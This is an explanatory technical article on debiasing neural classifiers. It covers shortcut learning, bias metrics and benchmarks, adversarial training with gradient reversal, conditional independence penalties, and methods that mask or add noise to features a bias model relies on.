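# Debiasing neural classifiers by suppressing the features a bias model relies on

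## Shortcuts in training data and the models built to find them

A neural classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes, using a rule it learns from labelled examples. Lopsided examples often produce a lopsided rule. If nearly all the blond people in a collection of portraits are women, a network that learns to recognise blond hair from it may end up judging hair colour partly by gender. Debiasing is the attempt to train or repair a classifier so that it does not rely on such clues. One family of debiasing methods trains a second model on the bias, works out which parts of the main network's internal representation that model relies on, and masks or damps those parts. These methods depend on the second model to identify the right parts, which it often fails to do.

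### From pixels to a shortcut

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of brightness values, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three such grids, or channels, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). A network processes these numbers in layers. The earlier layers, called the feature extractor, turn the image x into a list of numbers f = F(x), the features. The last layer or two turn the features into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Sentences go through the same two stages after each word is converted to a list of numbers. The network learns its features during training, which adjusts all its weights step by step to lower a loss. The loss is a penalty, averaged over the training examples, that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

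That average is where the trouble starts. Suppose the task is to tell deer from horses, and most of the deer photographs happen to be grey while most of the horse photographs are in colour. The example comes from Kurmi, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Based Activations for Accurate Bias-Free Learning*. Colour here is the *bias attribute*, a property of the input that goes with the class label in the training data but should not decide the answer. Grey deer and coloured horses follow the dominant link between class and colour, which makes them *bias-aligned* samples. Coloured deer and grey horses break it and are *bias-conflicting*. Inside the network, the parts of the representation that carry the animal are *class features* and the parts that carry the colour are *bias features*, though a single number may well carry some of both. Some invented counts:

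| Group | Kind | Training images | Test images | Correct in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey deer | aligned | 950 | 100 | 98 |
| Coloured deer | conflicting | 50 | 100 | 70 |
| Coloured horses | aligned | 950 | 100 | 96 |
| Grey horses | conflicting | 50 | 100 | 60 |

The rule "grey means deer" classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 training images correctly without using antlers or manes. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule a shortcut if it does well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. In one of their examples, a network detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Training of this kind settles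 on any feature that is enough to separate the classes in the training data, and nothing in that data marks shape as the intended clue and colour as an accident. A test set from the same source cannot expose the shortcut, because colour works there too. Collecting more data from that source does not stop a network from relying on colour either.

Text datasets contain shortcuts too. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe how words like "never" and "nobody" tend to appear in pairs labeled as contradictions in the crowdsourced training data, so a network can score well by spotting negations.

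A network trained on skewed data does not always learn a shortcut. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on handwritten digits, with 99% of the images of each digit in a colour assigned to that digit. A network trained to name the digit was 50% accurate on a test set where colour and digit were unlinked, compared with 96% for one trained on unlinked data. When the task was to name the colour, the accuracies were 99.97% and 100%. They concluded that a bias does harm when the bias attribute is easier to learn than the class.

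The 100 conflicting animals may not be enough to correct the rule, even though colour gets every one of them wrong, because a large network can memorise them individually without learning anything that helps it classify the next grey horse. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar pattern in celebrity portraits, where accuracy on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender was 99.9% in training and 41.1% in testing.

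### Measuring the damage

*Skew* is the share of a class's training examples that are bias-aligned, which is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, for deer and for horses. The other measures come from the test columns. Accuracy is (98 + 96) / 200 = 97% on bias-aligned images and (70 + 60) / 200 = 65% on bias-conflicting images. The *bias gap* is the difference, 32 percentage points. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy on any combination of class and bias attribute, here 60% for grey horses. On a test set with the same skew as the training data, the classifier would score 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 65 = 95.4%, which would hide its low accuracy on bias-conflicting images.

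The bias gap means little without the accuracies on aligned and conflicting images. A two-class classifier that is right on half the images in each group has a gap of zero but is no better than random guessing. The gap can also shrink only because accuracy on aligned images has dropped.

Skew is incomplete too, because it ignores how common each class is. Suppose the training set has 10,000 horses and 1,000 deer, and skew stays at 95% for both classes, so that 950 deer and 500 horses are grey. A grey image is then a deer only 66% of the time, which makes greyness a much weaker clue than it would be if the classes were the same size. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) objects to the usual measures partly for this reason. It instead takes one value of the attribute, such as grey, and measures how far the mix of classes among inputs with that value differs from the mix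 in the whole dataset.

### The recurring benchmarks

CIFAR-10S is the dataset closest to the running example, and its ten classes include deer and horses. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, made it from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs, 5,000 per class. In CIFAR-10S, five classes are 95% coloured and five are 95% grey, so the training set is half colour and half grey overall. The test set has two versions, one in colour and one in grey. An ordinary network trained on the skewed set labelled 89.0% of the coloured test images correctly, while one trained only on grey images labelled 93.0% of the same images correctly.

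Colored MNIST gives each of the ten handwritten digits its own colour, with some random variation in shade. It has 60,000 training images, and its bias attribute, colour, has ten values, compared with two in CIFAR-10S. Nam and colleagues use versions in which 95, 98, 99 or 99.5% of the images have the colour assigned to their digit, and the rest have one of the other nine colours. At 99.5%, only about 300 training images don't have their digit's assigned colour.

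CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity portraits labelled for 40 attributes, is already biased without modification. The usual task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the bias attribute, though some papers use heavy makeup as the class instead. Of the 162,770 training portraits, 1,387 show blond men. Wang and colleagues put the average gender skew across the attributes at 80%, much milder than in the synthetic sets.

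For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. An ordinary network's average test accuracy was 97.3% when the bird-background groups were weighted as in training, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

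Kuang and colleagues compare the purpose-built benchmarks with real data by measuring the share of samples that carry a strongly biased attribute value, meaning one that shifts the mix of classes by more than some threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the share is 8% in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs from the internet, and 15% in COMPAS, a set of risk scores for reoffending from a commercial algorithm. In the benchmarks it is 100%. Every benchmark image is either aligned or conflicting, while most samples in COCO and COMPAS are, by this count, neither, so the benchmarks test methods under unusual conditions.

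### The bias predictor and the biased classifier

Suppressing bias features requires some model of the bias. Two kinds are in use, and papers call both of them "biased", which invites confusion.

A *bias predictor* takes the main classifier's features as input and predicts the bias attribute, here grey or coloured. It is also called a discriminator, adversary or probe. Training one requires an attribute label for every training image. These labels take no effort for greyness but a lot of manual work for most other attributes. If a bias predictor can recover colour from the features, the features contain colour information, but the classifier may not use it. Wang and colleagues trained a network on coloured images only, so the difference between grey and coloured could not help it predict the class. A linear predictor could still use the network's features to tell grey images from coloured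 ones with 82% accuracy. Gradient reversal also uses a bias predictor, and trains the feature extractor to make it fail.

A *biased classifier* predicts the class, deer or horse, but relies on the bias attribute as much as possible. Training it requires class labels but no attribute labels. *Learning from Failure* trains one by emphasising the examples that are already easy for the network, on the assumption that these are the aligned ones. Another method is to withhold the evidence that the classifier should use. Nam and colleagues mention earlier work on answering questions about pictures in which the biased classifier received only the question.

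A bias predictor is correct when it names the attribute, and a biased classifier is correct when it names the class. In a dataset where most deer are grey and most horses are coloured, both are correct on a grey deer. On a grey horse, a bias predictor that reads colour off the features correctly outputs "grey", while a biased classifier that relies on colour wrongly outputs "deer". A mistake by the biased classifier is therefore a hint that the image is bias-conflicting, which is useful when the images have no colour labels. A mistake by the bias predictor is evidence about the predictor itself, because if it outputs "coloured" for a grey horse, it has probably inferred the colour from the animal being a horse.

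Either kind of *bias model* can supply a *mask*, a vector m of weights from 0 to 1 that multiplies the features. The main classifier then receives m₁f₁, m₂f₂ and so on, and a weight of 0 removes a feature entirely. The *mask condition* is the test that decides, for each sample, whether to apply the mask and in which direction. *Naive masking* has no such test and suppresses whatever features the bias predictor relies on, whether or not its prediction is right.

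### What a gradient measures

Building a mask requires knowing which features the bias model relies on, and this is usually judged from gradients. If s is an output score, such as the bias predictor's score for "grey", and fₖ is a single feature, the gradient ∂s/∂fₖ is the rate at which s changes when fₖ changes very slightly and all the other features stay fixed. Suppose that s = 3f₁ + 0.2f₂ − f₃. The gradients are 3, 0.2 and −1. Raising f₁ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, raising f₂ by the same amount raises it by only 0.002, and raising f₃ makes "grey" less likely. Real networks are not linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the fact that a linear formula approximates the score close to any one input, with the gradients as its weights. A large gradient therefore identifies a feature where a small change has a large effect on the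 score.

Simonyan and colleagues applied this to pixels. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applied it to internal features, which are what a mask acts on. In an image network, each such feature is a grid of values, one for each region of the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of a class score over that grid and treats the result as the feature's importance. It then adds up the features, weighted by importance, to produce a map of the image, and keeps only the positive part because negative regions probably belong to other classes. The method also takes little compute, since one backward pass, the operation that training already uses, yields the gradients for every feature at once.

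A gradient is still only a sign of reliance, and it can be zero for a feature the network uses. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although without x the output would be 0, so a mask based on gradients would not remove x. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue more broadly that every method of assigning importance to features rests on assumptions, and that gradient methods measure association, which amounts to causal influence only under conditions that rarely hold. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A gradient also describes the effect of a tiny change to a feature, whereas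 a mask of zeros removes the feature entirely. If the network is strongly nonlinear between the feature's current value and zero, the gradient may be a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

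## Training against a bias predictor, 2015 to 2021

Before researchers used a bias predictor's gradients to choose which features to mask, they used them to train the main network directly. Adversarial debiasing trains a bias predictor to infer the attribute from the features, and at the same time trains the feature extractor to make the predictor fail. If no predictor can distinguish grey animals from coloured ones by their features, a classifier that receives only those features cannot use colour.

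The standard method comes from a related problem, domain adaptation. Ganin and Lempitsky, in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014; published at a conference in 2015), wanted to train a classifier on labelled images from one source, such as synthetic pictures, and use it on another source for which they had no labels. They trained the features so that a second network could not predict which source an image came from. *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* (2018) is one of several later works that replace the source with a protected attribute.

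### One training step

The feature extractor F passes its features f to both the classifier C and the bias predictor D. The class loss L_c measures how badly C does, and the bias loss L_d how badly D does. Kurmi and colleagues write the combined cost as

cost = L_c − λ L_d

where λ is a positive number that sets how much hiding the attribute counts against naming the class. At each step:

- D changes its weights to lower L_d, so it gets better at naming the colour.
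- C changes its weights to lower L_c, so it gets better at naming the animal.
- F changes its weights to lower the whole cost, which means lowering L_c and raising L_d.

For a single weight θ in the feature extractor, the update is

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_c/∂θ − λ ∂L_d/∂θ)

where μ is the step size. With a plus sign in the bracket, F would learn to make colour easier to find.

Ordinary training software has no setting for a network whose parts have opposing objectives. Ganin and Lempitsky worked around this by placing a *gradient reversal layer* between F and D. In the forward pass, the layer leaves the features unchanged. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by −λ, so the standard training procedure produces all three updates at once. D is no longer needed after training. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) still uses the layer to hide gender from a network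 that outlines objects in images, and gives the bias predictor a learning rate five times the main network's.

The gradient must be reversed only where it passes from D into the features, while D itself is trained to predict the attribute as accurately as possible. Otherwise, as *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* points out, the network could keep excellent information about the attribute in its features and still predict it wrongly by swapping the answer just before the output.

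The update can weaken a feature that helps the classifier. Suppose that raising θ sharpens the network's response to antlers. This helps the classifier C, so ∂L_c/∂θ = −0.4. It also helps the bias predictor D, so ∂L_d/∂θ = −0.6. With λ = 1 the bracket comes to −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, so the weight goes down and the network gets worse at detecting antlers, because D relied on them more than C did.

### The price in accuracy

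On CIFAR-10S, Kurmi and colleagues measured a mean accuracy of 88.43% and a bias gap of 12.45 points for a network trained without debiasing. Adversarial training cut the gap to 0.37 points but lowered mean accuracy to 86.80%. Accuracy on bias-conflicting images rose from 82.30% to 86.61%, while accuracy on bias-aligned images fell from 94.75% to 86.98%, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the reduction in the gap.

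Wang and colleagues had found a larger drop in accuracy, from 88.5% for their plain network to 83.8% and 84.1% for two adversarial versions. Adversarial training did not remove colour from the features. A linear predictor trained on them afterwards still predicted it correctly 78.2% of the time, down from 99.0%. On CelebA, adversarial training lowered their precision score, averaged over 34 attributes and weighted to balance the genders, from 74.7% to 71.9%.

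The effect on accuracy varies, though. Both groups also tested a variant of CIFAR-10S in which photographs from another collection, ImageNet, replace the grey images. Wang and colleagues again saw accuracy fall, from 79.4% to 74.1% or 73.1%. Kurmi and colleagues saw it rise from 78.67% to 80.63%, with the bias gap roughly halved. Their adversarial networks also gained mean accuracy on Colored MNIST and CelebA, but in CelebA's hair-colour task the gap shrank only from 33.2 to 30.7 points. So the trade-off they set out to explain, in which mean accuracy falls as the gap shrinks, appears on just one of their own datasets. The results of adversarial training seem to depend heavily on its settings, and sometimes it fails to debias.

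### What the bias predictor reads

Kurmi and colleagues blame the bias predictor for the loss on CIFAR-10S. In the running example, the predictor can use the original shortcut in reverse, inferring colour from the animal. If it predicts "grey" for every deer and "coloured" for every horse, it is right on 1,900 of the 2,000 training animals without any information about colour. As adversarial training removes the colour information, the animal becomes the best remaining cue. The reversed gradient then pushes the feature extractor to remove information about antlers and manes, while the classifier's gradient pushes it to keep that information.

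Their evidence is a set of curves showing how often a bias predictor names the attribute correctly on CIFAR-10S, with aligned and conflicting images plotted separately. They compared three training regimes:

- On the features of a plainly trained network, the predictor did better on aligned images than on conflicting ones.
- On the features of an adversarially trained network, accuracy fell on both kinds of image, and on conflicting images it fell below chance.
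- When they combined adversarial training with a gradient mask that they designed around this diagnosis, accuracy stayed high on aligned images and dropped to nearly zero on conflicting ones.

Accuracy below chance may look like a very thorough removal of colour. It can't be, because a predictor with no information would be right about half the time when the attribute has two equally common values. To be wrong much more often than that, it needs information that points the wrong way. Three idealised predictors make the difference clear:

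| What the predictor reads | Correct on aligned images | Correct on conflicting images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Class | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Predicting colour from class gives the wrong answer on conflicting images, because their colour is unusual for their class. Average accuracy on a balanced test set doesn't show this, since a predictor that uses only the class scores 50%, the same as one that uses no information. That score can easily be mistaken for a success.

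Low accuracy on the conflicting images is not enough on its own to establish class reading. Gradient reversal rewards the feature extractor for making the predictor wrong, so the extractor could in principle drive accuracy below chance by scrambling the colour signal. But that would also lower accuracy on aligned images. High accuracy on aligned images together with almost none on conflicting ones is hard to explain except by class reading, and this pattern appeared with the mask. The curves for plain adversarial training are weaker evidence because both accuracies fell.

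None of this proves that class reading *causes* the drop in the classifier's accuracy, and Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation. Features can separate grey images from coloured ones even without skewed training data, as they found with a network trained only on coloured images. If that ability comes naturally with learning to recognise objects, they argue, then suppressing it should make the features worse. Their example is a bank that must ignore gender when it assesses a loan. An applicant's job as a nurse suggests that she is a woman, but it is also relevant to the loan, so deleting it makes the assessment worse. If they are right, training against a predictor that reads colour perfectly would still harm the classifier. A formal proof developed this concern further in 2022. Their plot of the adversarially trained features shows the object classes overlapping, which is consistent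 with either explanation.

### Attributes that survive the training

A bias predictor can also mislead in the opposite direction, by falling to chance level while the attribute is still present in the features. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. They trained one network to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, and an adversary to recover the author's race, which was labeled using dialect. Each combination of sentiment and race was equally common, so chance was 50%. The adversary's accuracy stayed near that level during training. They then froze the network and trained a new predictor, the "attacker", on its features, using the same architecture and data as for the adversary.

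The adversary finished at 49.0% accuracy in predicting race from the sentiment network, while the attacker reached 56.0%. In the other three pairings of task and attribute, attackers recovered race, gender or age 57.3% to 63.1% of the time. Without adversarial training, an attacker recovered race from the sentiment network 64.5% of the time, so the training reduced recovery, but it also lowered sentiment accuracy by 2.7 points.

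Making the adversary stronger helped only a little. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. Raising λ to 5 also prevented the network from learning the sentiment task.

Elazar and Goldberg also built a skewed version, in which the mix of authors differed between positive and negative tweets. They anticipated the later diagnosis by training and testing the attacker on balanced data, because otherwise it could do well just by predicting sentiment. The adversary, which learns alongside the classifier, still trained on the skewed data. A standard adversary cut the attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%, but adversaries with larger hidden layers cut it only to between 63.8% and 69.4%. This would be expected if the extra capacity went into predicting sentiment, although the experiment doesn't test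 this.

The true extent of the leakage is disputed. In 2019 Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, re-examined the experiments in *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited*. For the task of detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, they found that the attacker generalised poorly, both to new tweets of the same kind and to other kinds of text, so some of the apparent leakage was specific to the sample. The original paper had reported the opposite for sentiment and race, where the attacker did slightly better on 166,000 unseen tweets, at 59.7%. Neither result makes the adversary's own score a reliable measure of success, and training a fresh predictor remains the better check.

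### Asking for independence within each class

If the harm comes from the bias predictor using class information, one remedy is to stop penalising the features for carrying that information. Standard adversarial debiasing tries to make the features independent of the bias attribute. *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) requires this independence only among examples with the same label, so the features should not reveal colour among deer or among horses.

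In the running example, a perfect classifier labels all 1,000 deer in the training set "deer", and 950 of them are grey. Its output therefore predicts colour with 95% accuracy, so the classifier is biased by the standard goal even though it never uses colour. Among the deer alone, its output is always the same and reveals nothing about colour.

Reimers and colleagues prove the point for a linear model with a single-number label. Let s be the true signal, such as the shape of the animal, and let the label be y = ζs. In skewed data the bias attribute is b = αs + n, where n is noise unrelated to s, and α is zero only if there is no skew. A perfect classifier outputs ŷ = ζs. Its covariance with the attribute, a measure of how far the two vary together, is

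cov(ŷ, b) = αζ var(s)

which is not zero. A loss that pushes this quantity down has to weaken the link between the output and the signal. To condition on the label, subtract from ŷ and b whatever y predicts about them. Since ŷ equals y, nothing of ŷ is left, and the remaining covariance is exactly zero. The perfect classifier pays no penalty.

The proof assumes that the attribute has no real connection with the class once the classifier is in use. Reimers and colleagues describe a case that meets this assumption, a camera system that detects the risk of aquaplaning. The dangerous examples all come from one test track, so the background predicts danger in training but not on the road. A system that predicts absence from work doesn't meet the assumption, because sex also affects absence in the real world, through pregnancy.

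In their experiments the new goal clearly beats the old one. They used photographs of cats and dogs and varied the share of dogs with dark fur, with the opposite share for cats, then tested on a balanced set:

| Dark-furred dogs in training | Plain training | Independence | Independence given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 85.5% |
| 50% (no skew) | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
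| 80% | 82.9% | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

Both penalties use the same statistical measure of dependence, so conditioning is the only difference between them. Conditioning removes the accuracy loss caused by the standard penalty at every skewed setting in the table. The conditional penalty's gain over plain training is much smaller. With 10% dark-furred dogs, skew lowers the plain network's accuracy by 5.9 points compared with balanced data, and the conditional penalty recovers 0.1 points. With 90%, it recovers 1.8 of the 8.6 points lost.

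The gains were larger on tiny synthetic images in which every training cross was green and every training square violet. Plain training reached 81.9% accuracy at recognising shape, and the conditional methods reached 84.0% to 85.4%. However, Reimers and colleagues tuned the conditional methods on an unbiased validation set, which people with skewed data usually lack. For the rival methods, they used published settings where these existed.

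Two of Reimers and colleagues' three versions measure dependence with a formula and have no *bias predictor*, so they don't show whether conditioning stops such a predictor from relying on the class. The natural test is to give the predictor the true class as an extra input. It then doesn't need to infer the class from the features, so the reversed gradient should leave class features intact. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) had proposed such an adversary in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, and Reimers and colleagues included it in their comparison. It did no better than the ordinary adversaries. It reached 74.7% on the synthetic shapes, well below plain training. On the cats and dogs it reached 78.5% with 10% dark-furred dogs and 73.1% with 90%.

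Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, did somewhat better by giving the bias predictor, or adversary, a separate set of weights for each class plus a shared set. They compared the fairest models that lost at most 5% accuracy during development. On tweets, accuracy was 72.3% with plain training, 68.1% with a standard adversary and 70.3% with the class-aware one, which also left slightly smaller differences between groups than the standard one. The standard adversary's accuracy varied by about ten points from run to run, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. On short biographies, the three accuracies were 81.5%, 77.2% and 77.6%, so the class-aware adversary recovered little of the lost accuracy.

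A shortage of conflicting examples probably explains part of the disappointing results. Among deer, predicting "grey" is right 95% of the time, and the predictor can learn how the features encode colour only from the 50 coloured deer in every 1,000. Reimers and colleagues warn that small samples harm conditional tests more than unconditional ones, and training estimates the conditional tests on small batches. A batch of 64 animals from the running example contains about three conflicting ones.

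## First attempts to damp the features themselves, 2017 to 2021

Adversarial training adjusts the whole feature extractor and gives no direct control over which features lose information. To be more selective, some researchers measured how much a network relied on each pixel, word or internal feature, then discouraged that reliance or weakened the feature. Most of these measures came from work on explaining predictions.

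### Penalising reliance on parts of the input

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, assumed that someone marks the parts of each input that should not affect the answer. Let A_d be 1 if pixel d is off limits and 0 otherwise. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the weights small, the loss for one training example is

loss = −log p_y + λ Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

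where x_d is the value of pixel d, p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k, and y is the correct class. The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong answer. The second adds up the squared gradients at the forbidden pixels, so a gradient of 3 costs 9λ and a gradient of 0.2 costs only 0.04λ. Gradients at the other pixels cost nothing.

Ross and colleagues left the image intact instead of deleting the marked pixels because the marks may be imprecise, even when people make them. They also decided against the reverse method, forcing gradients to be large in the relevant regions. A network that is already sure of its answer should have small gradients there too, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be otherwise.

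They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with an added shortcut. Each training image had a small grey square in one corner, and its shade depended on the digit, from 255 for a 0 down to 30 for a 9. In the test images the shade was random. A plain network was 99.6% accurate in training but only 55% in testing, compared with 96% in testing without the squares. When they marked the squares as forbidden, test accuracy returned to the level without squares.

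λ is hard to choose because a network that uses the shortcut scores better than one that doesn't when the validation images contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the two terms of the loss are about the same size, which requires no unbiased data.

Someone still has to know where the bias is. In a toy dataset that a network could solve from either the corner pixels or the top row, networks always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made them switch to the top-row rule. Fifty marked images were enough if some appeared in every training batch. In a version without human marks, the researchers trained a network, selected the pixels where its gradients were largest, and trained a second network with a penalty on those pixels. On the digits with grey squares, one round of this restored normal accuracy. But a person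 has to inspect the networks and decide which uses the right evidence.

Marking pixels wouldn't help much with the grey deer. Every pixel in the photograph carries colour, including the ones that show the antlers, so penalising colour pixel by pixel would also penalise the animal. A network's internal features may separate the colour from the animal better.

### Dropping or shrinking internal features

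The simplest way to remove an internal feature from a trained classifier is to set its weight in the last layer to zero. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, did this to correct a different problem that they also call bias: predicting one class more often than it occurs. They traced part of the problem to gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network. When data are scarce, gradient descent gives too much weight to features that are only weakly related to the class. One such feature does little harm, but hundreds that favour the same class make the classifier predict it too often, even when both classes are equally common.

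Their more successful remedy measures each feature's influence, which is the gradient of the output with respect to that feature, averaged over the data. It keeps the features with the strongest positive and negative influence and sets the weights of the rest to zero. It chooses how many to keep by searching for the smallest bias it can reach without increasing the training error. One of their networks, which judged whether celebrity portraits were "attractive", predicted one class 7.7 percentage points too often. The remedy cut this to 0.2 points, and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. On a small medical dataset about prostate cancer, the bias fell from 47.3 to 10.0 points and accuracy rose from 52.7% to 90.2%. But on synthetic data they had designed to show the problem, the bias fell only from 24.1 to 23.6 points.

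Zeroing weights in this way amounts to applying the same *mask* of zeros and ones to every input. It probably wouldn't remove a shortcut, because it discards weak features, and colour is a very strong feature in the deer and horse data.

Removing a shortcut requires choosing features based on the bias attribute. In *Attribute Aware Filter-Drop for Bias Invariant Classification*, Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2020) trained one network to predict both the class and the attribute. Their method learns which features are useful for predicting the attribute and eliminates them from the class prediction. On two face datasets, UTKFace and FairFace, they reported similar performance across ethnic groups, even with highly skewed training data.

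On skewed data, however, features that respond to antlers also help predict "grey", so a rule that drops every feature useful for predicting the attribute may drop the antler features too.

Majumdar, Singh and Vatsa (2021), in *Attention Aware Debiasing for Unbiased Model Prediction*, replaced the all-or-nothing choice with weights between 0 and 1. They kept a pretrained feature extractor fixed and added two small networks, which they call attention modules. One gives each feature a weight m for its importance to the main task, and the other gives it a weight s for its importance to the sensitive attribute. The main classifier then receives

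m · (1 − s) · f

in place of the feature f. With m = 0.8 and s = 0.9, only 8% of the feature's value gets through. The formula doesn't depend on whether the attribute prediction is right for the image in question, which makes this *naive masking*. Kurmi and colleagues added such a condition in 2022.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on predicting gender from police photographs in the MORPH collection, with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute. Accuracy rose from 92.5% to 96.0% for white faces and from 94.2% to 94.8% for Black faces, so the gap between them shrank from 1.7 to 1.3 points. With age as the attribute, the gap shrank from 3.4 to 2.0 points. But the researchers had balanced the training data by gender, ethnicity and age. In balanced data, knowing a person's gender does not help to predict ethnicity, so training does not push the attribute module to pick out gender features.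 The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the method would work on skewed data, where the antler problem arises.

### Noise scaled by attention

Filter-drop and its successor need attribute labels, but for text it is often unclear which attribute to label. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) avoided attribute labels by using a *biased classifier*, which predicts the class from superficial evidence. The paper's main model was BERT, a language model that splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them in 12 layers. Each layer produces a list of features for every token.

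They placed the biased classifier on top of layer 3. Earlier research had found that BERT's lower layers mostly encode vocabulary and grammar, so a small classifier at that depth should pick up shortcuts such as "a negation means a contradiction". It works in three steps:

- It computes a score for each token i from the token's features hᵢ, and converts the scores into attention weights aᵢ that are positive and add up to 1.
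- It averages the features of all the tokens using these weights, v = Σ aᵢhᵢ.
- It predicts the class from v alone.

A token with a large weight contributes most to the average, so the attention weights serve as the measure of reliance and the method needs no gradients for this purpose. During training, Ghaddar and colleagues changed the features that the main model passes on to layer 4:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + aᵢzᵢ

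where zᵢ is random Gaussian noise with an average of zero. Suppose that a pair of sentences has 11 tokens and that the biased classifier gives "not" a weight of 0.7 and each of the others 0.03. The noise on "not" is then about 23 times as strong as the noise on any other word. The word is still there, but its features are less reliable, so the main model can lower its loss by using the rest of the sentence. At test time there is no noise, and the biased classifier plays no part.

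The noise affects all of a token's features at once, whatever information they encode. If "not" really does make one sentence contradict the other, the noise also makes that harder for the classifier to learn.

A second mechanism changes how much each training example counts. Let p_b be the probability that the biased classifier gives to the correct class, and p_m the probability that the main model gives to it. The example's weights in the two losses are

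main model: 1 − p_b if p_b > 0.8, otherwise 1

biased classifier: p_m if p_m < 0.5, otherwise 1

If the biased classifier assigns 95% probability to the correct answer, a shortcut can probably solve the example, so it has a weight of only 0.05 in the main model's training. At 79% it would have full weight. The other rule holds back examples that are still difficult for the main model, so that the biased classifier learns mainly from easy ones. Both models train at the same time, and the method adds only about 0.5 million parameters, compared with 110 million for an earlier method that used a second copy of BERT.

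### How much the noise contributed

Ghaddar and colleagues trained on three tasks and tested each on a set designed to defeat the usual shortcuts. For natural language inference, the test set was HANS, in which two sentences can share most of their words without one following from the other. FEVER-Symmetric tests whether a model can check a claim against evidence without relying on cues in the claim's wording. PAWS contains pairs of sentences with very similar words, and the model has to decide whether they mean the same thing. The table gives average accuracy over six runs for the debiased versions:

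| Version | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 62.4% | 55.1% | 33.5% |
| Full method | 71.2% | 63.8% | 46.5% |
| Without noise | 68.6% | 61.6% | 42.4% |
| Without reweighting the main model | 62.8% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Without reweighting the biased classifier | 64.6% | 60.3% | 39.7% |

The full method gains 8.8, 8.7 and 13.0 points over plain BERT. Without noise, it gains 6.2, 6.5 and 8.9 points, so reweighting provides about 70% of the improvement and noise the rest. When the main model's examples all count equally, noise adds less, with gains of 2.3 points on FEVER-Symmetric, 3.2 on PAWS and only 0.4 on HANS, where results varied by more than a point between runs. Ghaddar and colleagues say noise alone adds 2 to 3 points, which doesn't fit the HANS result.

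The result on HANS may be weak because attention weights have to add up to 1. If a shortcut depends on many words at once, as word overlap does, each word may receive only a little noise. But noise helped more on PAWS, which also tests word overlap.

Even the 30% may not all come from suppressing the right features, because random noise in the hidden layers can make a network generalise better wherever it is added. Ghaddar and colleagues compared noise scaled by attention only with no noise. Separating the two effects would require comparing it with the same amount of noise spread evenly over the tokens.

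The biased classifier can become too good, as the last row of the table shows. Without its reweighting rule, it learned more of the real task and was confidently right on 28% of the FEVER training examples, up from 16%. Many examples that no shortcut could solve then got less weight in the main model's training, and the model's accuracy fell on the ordinary test sets as well. One such example pairs "well his knees were bothering him yeah" with "He was in tip-top condition". Recognising the contradiction requires understanding both sentences, but the biased classifier gave the right answer a probability of 0.77 without the reweighting rule, and close to zero with it. Bias predictors that read the class have a similar problem, because in both cases the method treats class information as bias.

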